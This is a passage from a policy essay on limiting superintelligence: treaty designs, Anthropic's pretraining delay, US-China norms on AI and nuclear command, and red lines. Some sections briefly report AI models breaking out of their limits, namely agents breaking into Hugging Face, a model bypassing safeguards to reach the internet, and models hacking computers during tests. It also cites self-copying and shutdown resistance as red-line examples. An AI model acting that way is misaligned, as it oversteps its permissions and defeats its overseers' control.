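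The design may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. Sanders and Casar say that today's models can already automate such research. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less if AI systems were doing the work.

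A secret government project is another danger. If one side suspected the other of cheating, it might decide that racing was safer than waiting. MIRI's draft therefore lets members demand inspections at short notice, and requires a country that withdraws to spend twelve months dismantling its ability to build superintelligence. But a government determined to race could refuse to cooperate, and the other members would have to decide whether to attack it.

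### Pressure from middle powers

Under another design, middle powers would sign a treaty without waiting for either superpower. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Middle powers cannot seriously compete to build superintelligence, but together they are important trading partners. Members would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft and press other countries to do the same.

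Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. If an outsider crossed an agreed line in its research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the group. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

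This plan can work on a government that feels no shame, as long as isolation would harm it more than it expects superintelligence to benefit it. As the coalition grew, each superpower could hurt its rival by joining, and the last one outside would be under great pressure to join too.

The coalition might break up before then. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips, but they rely on the United States for security. Alliance ties have already kept the Netherlands and South Korea out of the nuclear ban. Washington could threaten or reward each member separately, and a country that expected others to give in would have little reason to hold out.

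An essay from the research group Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice, urging them to help the United States beat China and to use America's need for their help as leverage. A government that expects an American company to build superintelligence anyway might prefer this to a trade war with Washington.

The pressure would also have to start early, when fewer governments thought it was necessary. A superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept huge temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance. Threats of force would not be very credible either, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

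### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has decided on its own to postpone training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

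Amodei called six weeks, the length of Anthropic's pretraining pause, "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay.

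Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would matter more if the company kept doing it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project has some reason to emphasize how little a short slowdown achieves because it wants a much longer one.

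Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a delay is real. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one group of models and was now refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

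Anthropic has said that a pause would need participation from the other leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic accepted the later delay without waiting for its rivals, which counts somewhat against his view.

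### The case for a partial ban

A ban that some developers ignore could still buy time for safety research. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Companies outside the United States certainly want to continue. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

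Six months is short by the campaigners' own standards. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe, and Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026), but its plan relies on international cooperation.

Supporters can also argue that a partial ban prepares governments and companies for a crisis. MIRI notes that political will often seems absent until an alarming event suddenly creates it. The blogger thezvi warned in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if nobody has done the groundwork by then, it will be too late to coordinate well.

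Some evidence suggests that accidents lead to restraint. OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Sam Altman later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adjust. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. But the pause and the delay were temporary decisions by one company about its own models.

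Some crises could weaken a ban, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine weakened the landmine treaty. An accident at an AI company might strengthen a ban on superintelligence, but news that China was about to build superintelligence could destroy the ban. Preparation would help most with inspections, which rivals need time to design and test. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with little setup time.

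Early restraint might also make a later agreement easier. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. If governments wait, they will also find it harder to track chips as more countries acquire them.

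There is only weak evidence that restraint by one side brings the other to an agreement. Russia did not match the nuclear cuts that Barack Obama offered in 2013. His offer was conditional, so actually pausing AI development might be more persuasive. But rivals could also see a pause as a chance to catch up, which is why Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Roger Dearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, used hypothetical numbers to explain Anthropic's position. In his example, a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds the technology quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. If a rival will carry on regardless, the company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

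But the company's decision might influence its rivals. If it counts as a good outcome when nobody builds superintelligence, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that all the others stop too is above 50 percent. In the example with five independent developers, the chance that the other four all stop is 13 percent without stigma and 41 percent with it. Stopping first would still be the worse choice, but stigma brings the chance much closer to 50 percent, and it could pass that level if rivals tended to copy restraint.

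## Narrow limits that major powers accept and comprehensive bans they reject

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a ban on nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons or superintelligence. But since 2024 the two countries have agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that the two governments need a channel for AI incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed that AI should not start major military operations by itself. These narrow limits on use have the support of the two countries whose refusal matters most, and leave both free to keep developing AI. Yet when other governments wrote human control of nuclear weapons into a UN resolution in December 2025, the United States voted against it and China abstained.

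### What the major powers have accepted

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What they promised | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and nearly 60 other countries | To keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command | Not binding |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | The United States and China | To keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
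| Incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | To set up a way of communicating about AI incidents | Not a treaty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | To monitor their most advanced models and let outsiders audit the controls | Voluntary |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | The United States and China, by the American account | To involve people in military decisions that use AI | Not a treaty |

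When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on November 16, 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision but not the systems that warn of an attack or suggest how to respond. The United States, France and Britain made a wider promise together in 2022, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons.

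Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel at a summit in Washington. They also agreed to hold talks in November on the risks and benefits of AI, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if a model from its own country caused serious trouble. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

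Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Later in the interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while under the second a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

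Wider groups of countries have found it harder to agree. In February 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, hosted by the Netherlands in The Hague. The United States also announced its own political declaration there. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, and both the United States and China declined. Over the same period, the two governments have become more willing to make promises to each other.

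The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. It also asks them to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, with an independent committee of the board overseeing everything. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord also asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

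### The vote on nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications networks warn leaders of an attack, help them decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on whether people should stay in control of these networks as governments add AI to them. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

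The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of these systems until governments have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies promising that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments how they carry these policies out. This reporting is voluntary, and states may withhold anything that would harm their national security. Such resolutions are not binding, so a government could have voted for this one without changing any of its computers.

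Even so, none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain and France are the most puzzling opponents, because they had already made a public promise covering actions that inform a nuclear decision, which is close to the resolution's request.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarizes the explanations governments gave (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). Russia said it was too early to discuss the matter in the General Assembly because the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not mention how AI could benefit nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought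 the resolution ignored other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons, as well as differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

The complaint about benefits is accurate. The resolution mentions opportunities only for AI that helps to verify disarmament and make it irreversible. It omits other benefits a government might hope for, such as earlier warning of an attack, which would give leaders more time to think. Still, this was a small reason for Britain and France to vote against a principle they had already endorsed. They could have voted yes and explained their reservation afterward, as governments often do.

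### Who proposes a norm and what comes with it

The draft's first sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, according to the United Nations' record of the draft resolution (2025). All six are full members of the nuclear ban treaty, and they tied the rule about AI to the treaty's aim of eliminating nuclear weapons. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in two pages, and the preamble adds that measures to reduce nuclear risks "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". A government that voted yes would have endorsed human control as a temporary arrangement until nuclear weapons are abolished.

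The nuclear-armed states do not necessarily object to such language. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which covers the session's resolutions on nuclear weapons, France, Britain and the United States said they "share the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", but they want to pursue it step by step and among themselves. The resolution would also have let states without nuclear weapons set expectations for how nuclear-armed states run their most secret systems. RSIS suggests that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating such expectations. That would fit the 2017 joint statement in which the United States, Britain and France rejected in advance any claim that the ban treaty could create customary law.

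Two other votes that day help separate these motives. The figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China, India, Pakistan |
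| AI in the military generally | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China |

Britain and France opposed only the resolution on nuclear command, so they evidently do not mind the General Assembly discussing military AI. Their objection must concern nuclear weapons or how that resolution dealt with them. The United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions, which suggests that they object to the General Assembly setting any rules for AI.

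The identity of the sponsors probably mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of what they proposed. The Netherlands and South Korea, which both rely on American nuclear protection, had introduced the resolution on military AI, and it also contained nothing about abolition. Governments seem to find it awkward to combine nuclear weapons with other military uses of AI, even when an ally proposes it. The first version of the American political declaration of 2023 included a promise of human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed that November left it out.

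Forty-four countries without nuclear weapons opposed the resolution on human control of nuclear command or abstained, so the vote was only partly a split between states that have nuclear weapons and states that don't, as Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes it. On the same day, 119 countries supported a resolution welcoming the nuclear ban treaty, almost exactly as many as supported human control, a rule that most people would consider obvious. But the human control resolution drew far less opposition, with 9 votes against it compared with 45 against the ban treaty resolution. Some governments that reject the ban treaty must have been unwilling to vote against human control, so they abstained or supported it.

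### The American reversal

The United States voted against the general resolution in 2025, under Trump, after voting for a similar text in 2024, under Biden. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime".

The resolution was at most a very small step along such a path. It invited governments to three days of informal discussion in Geneva and asked UN staff to write a summary. The United States still did not support it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win American support by keeping proposals modest. An administration that opposes international control of AI on principle can treat even a meeting as the beginning of a treaty.

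The reversal also shows how easily a government can take back a promise that has no legal force, since Trump did not have to withdraw from anything or give notice. The principle of human control survived the change of president better than the resolution did. Biden and Xi agreed on it for nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump and Xi reportedly extended it to other military decisions. American policy changed more on who should write the rules than on whether people should stay in charge.

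### The case for narrow norms

Narrow norms can bind the countries whose conduct matters. None of the nuclear ban treaty's 75 members owns a nuclear weapon, while the United States and China, which affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, own thousands between them. If that statement makes either country slightly less likely to rely on a faulty computer in a crisis, it could save more lives than a total ban observed only by countries with no nuclear weapons.

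These limits also fit the theory of stigma better than most bans do. Goffman thought people feel stigma only if they share the standard they have broken. Nuclear-armed states do not believe owning the weapons is disgraceful, but several have said publicly that a machine should not decide to use them. If one of these governments gave that decision to AI, its critics could quote its own words. After years of publicly calling the practice wrong, the government would struggle to do as Cuba did and boast of what others condemned.

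A rule about launching nuclear weapons is also easier to explain than one about autonomous weapons as a class, since nobody has to decide whether a missile defense system or a guided drone counts as one. People have long feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Price argued that prohibitions last when campaigners connect a weapon with something people already reject, and a computer starting a nuclear war is about as widely rejected as anything in military affairs.

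Such agreements can build trust between rivals who would never start with a treaty. Wang Zichen, a Chinese think tank analyst, told ABC News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make relations more durable. Officials who have used an incident channel to discuss a small accident will know whom to call about a large one. An inspection system for superintelligence would need a lot of this contact beforehand.

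Outsiders can test some narrow promises soon, while the theory that a ban will stigmatize its holdouts takes decades to test. Under the White House Accord, the companies have until December 31, 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. By February 2027, anyone will be able to ask which companies have hired an auditor and what the auditor may look at.

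### The case against

The main objection to these promises is that they require little sacrifice. No American or Chinese leader was planning to give up the decision to start a nuclear war, which is among the powers they guard most closely. Explaining why the November understanding was possible, Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead of China. That week, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments agreed on a limit that neither thought would slow its own progress, much as the major powers had agreed to give up blinding lasers.

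A promise can be useful even if nobody currently wants to break it. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which was meant to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A government that feared a surprise attack might want a similar system that uses AI. The resolution on nuclear command lists public promises by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none by Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

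Verification is a more serious problem. No government will let foreigners inspect its nuclear command system, and an inspection would reveal little anyway, because human control depends on how much an officer knows, how much time there is, and whether anyone dares to contradict the machine. RSIS explains why the person at the end of the process may have little real control. Developers cannot know how well an AI warning system would perform in a nuclear crisis, because there is hardly any data from real ones. An enemy could secretly corrupt its training data. The system may also work so fast that leaders feel they have no time to think, and they may trust its advice because it seems more objective than a person's.

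A president could therefore keep the promise of November 2024 and still start a war because of an AI system's mistake. The resolution tried to address this by covering the whole command system instead of just the final decision. That is an advantage of the version the nuclear-armed states refused, and a reason to doubt that the version they accepted is enough.

Narrow rules can also make what they leave out seem acceptable. A rule that AI must not launch a "major" military operation without a person may imply that it can launch a minor one. The White House Accord treats the development of more powerful AI as normal, provided that companies supervise it properly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were now "accepting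 responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". Tom Wheeler objects that companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

This objection is stronger for the accord than for the nuclear promise. Hardly anyone will conclude that an AI-assisted warning system is safe because a person makes the final decision, but an investor or a member of Congress could easily conclude that a company with two sets of auditors and a board committee has its technology under control. The accord followed several incidents in which the signatories' models got into other people's computers during tests. Anthropic alone had reported four cases. An auditor can check whether a company noticed and fixed such problems, but nobody yet knows how to certify that a much more capable model won't cause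 worse ones.

### Test bans and promises not to fight

Nuclear history offers a long record of narrow limits existing alongside demands for abolition. The best of them are the bans on testing.

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and in children's teeth. Many of the people who protested wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but stopping the tests became the demand with the broadest appeal. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Two months earlier, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline, which they had badly needed during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October.

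The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. For critics of narrow limits, the treaty is a strong example of a rule that addresses a harm people can see but does not limit the weapons themselves.

However, the Partial Test Ban Treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined it. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. China conducted its last atmospheric test in 1980. Supporters of the nuclear ban hope their own treaty will influence holdouts too. As with landmines, though, the holdouts could follow most of the rule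 with little military disadvantage, because testing underground would serve their purposes nearly as well.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. It has never come into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after India and Pakistan held tests in 1998. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six North Korean explosions.

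Seismic sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometers away, so a government that breaks a test ban will be found out within hours. The AI promises can't be monitored this way, because a general who starts to rely too heavily on a computer produces no comparable signal.

Promises about using nuclear weapons are closer to the AI agreements, since both depend on what leaders intend. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated this in January 2022. Less than two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin placed its strategic forces on special alert.

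Trump, Xi and Putin again repeated the sentence about nuclear war in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence but told Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) that "we need much more than rhetoric". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, was harsher and noted that the text left out the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

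The sentence may still do some good. China has long resisted nuclear talks with the other two, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, so even a vague promise of dialogue is slightly more than it usually offers. But after 41 years the promise has not stopped governments from making nuclear threats, and critics rarely manage to embarrass anyone with it. On this record, a narrow norm restrains governments much better when others can detect a violation, and otherwise mainly restates what leaders already intend to do.

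Neither the test bans nor the nuclear ban treaty has eliminated any warheads, but the test bans at least changed what nuclear-armed states did.

### Whether a radical demand helps a modest one

Supporters of a ban sometimes argue that demanding one makes smaller steps look reasonable. If enough people demand abolition, a government may offer a test ban to satisfy them. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. But a radical demand can also make the whole cause look extreme.

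In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements. People became more supportive of a moderate group when they also read about a radical one, but the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda. Campaigns for AI bans have mostly used petitions and bills, so the study gives them little reason to expect that demanding a comprehensive ban will help others win narrower limits. However, the study measured the opinions of ordinary people, and a government under pressure from a ban campaign may behave differently.

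The White House Accord was more likely Washington's response to the summer's run of security failures, as Basu presents it, than an example of the effect. The companies did sign it six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, and a company threatened with that bill's penalties would naturally prefer an auditor. But the bill had little chance of passing, though it may have added a little pressure.

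A ban and safety standards seem to compete for support to some extent, since most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey chose standards when offered both. Campaigners who want standards could use the demand for a ban to make their own proposal look moderate. This competition is a greater risk for those who want the ban, because many of their supporters would settle for standards.

This seems to have happened after the test ban of 1963. The historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons faded afterward, partly because the treaty had removed the danger people worried about most. The movement did not return on the same scale until the late 1970s, and by then the arsenals were much larger. The treaty was worth having, but it did not lead quickly to disarmament.

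Governments can also offer a narrow norm as a substitute for a ban. The United States has promoted voluntary rules on military AI since 2023 while opposing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In Geneva in November 2026, it cited Trump and Xi's discussion of human control when it opposed a mandate to negotiate such a treaty. Supporters of a treaty can reasonably suspect that the promise of human control was useful to Washington partly as an argument against one.

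Campaigners make a mistake when they treat anything short of a ban as worthless. *Transformer*'s criticism of this "ban or bust" attitude applies even more clearly to nuclear command than to autonomous weapons. China and the United States agree with Austria and Mexico that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they agree on this more than on almost anything else in the field. Yet the December 2025 vote made them look as if they were on opposite sides.

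The resolution's sponsors mentioned abolition so often because they understandably did not want to suggest that nuclear weapons would be acceptable as long as a person pressed the button. But this wording probably made the rule on human control harder for its most important targets to accept. The sponsors could have proposed a short text on human control and left abolition to the resolution on the ban treaty that passed the same day. Russia and the United States might still have voted against the short text, but Britain and France would have found a no vote much harder to explain, and a refusal would have been better evidence of bad faith.

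Part of the resolution already works this way, by noting what China, the United States, France and Britain have each declared in their own words and urging other countries to make similar declarations. Countries without nuclear weapons can cite this list when they ask Russia, India or Pakistan to make a declaration. The list also makes it harder for a later American president to deny that the promise was made. Having powerful states word their own commitments while other states record them may work better than having either side draft alone.

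### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tries to combine the two approaches. The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those prohibitions. The call does not fix the list, but its organizers' examples include launching nuclear weapons, killing people autonomously, conducting mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down.

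A red line is narrower than a ban on superintelligence because companies could still build any system that does not cross it. It is wider than the major powers' promises because it would apply to everyone and be enforced. By early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement.

The list mixes limits that the United States and China have accepted with ones they have resisted. The vote on nuclear command suggests that governments will reject a limit they agree with if it is attached to one they don't, although a single agreement could help if governments that already accept a rule on nuclear launch felt pressure to accept the rest. Separate agreements on each red line would be slower and less inspiring, but a dispute about drones would not hold up a rule about nuclear weapons.

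Hacking by AI models shows that companies and their harshest critics can roughly agree on a danger and still disagree about what should follow. The White House Accord says that models should not break into other systems in unintended ways, and Sanders and Casar's bill lists the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers as a sign of approaching superintelligence. Under the accord, a company that finds the problem must fix it and report to a committee of its own board, while the bill would make it illegal for anyone to possess a system with that ability.

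The same gap limits what narrow norms can do about superintelligence. If the campaigners are right about the risk of extinction, the dangerous act is building the system, and a rule about who launches nuclear weapons does not prevent that. An incident channel might help more, because a government that learned of a serious accident abroad would have a reason to slow its own companies. In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) thinks the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be the two governments' first joint limit on how companies develop AI, and the first that might set either country back in the race.
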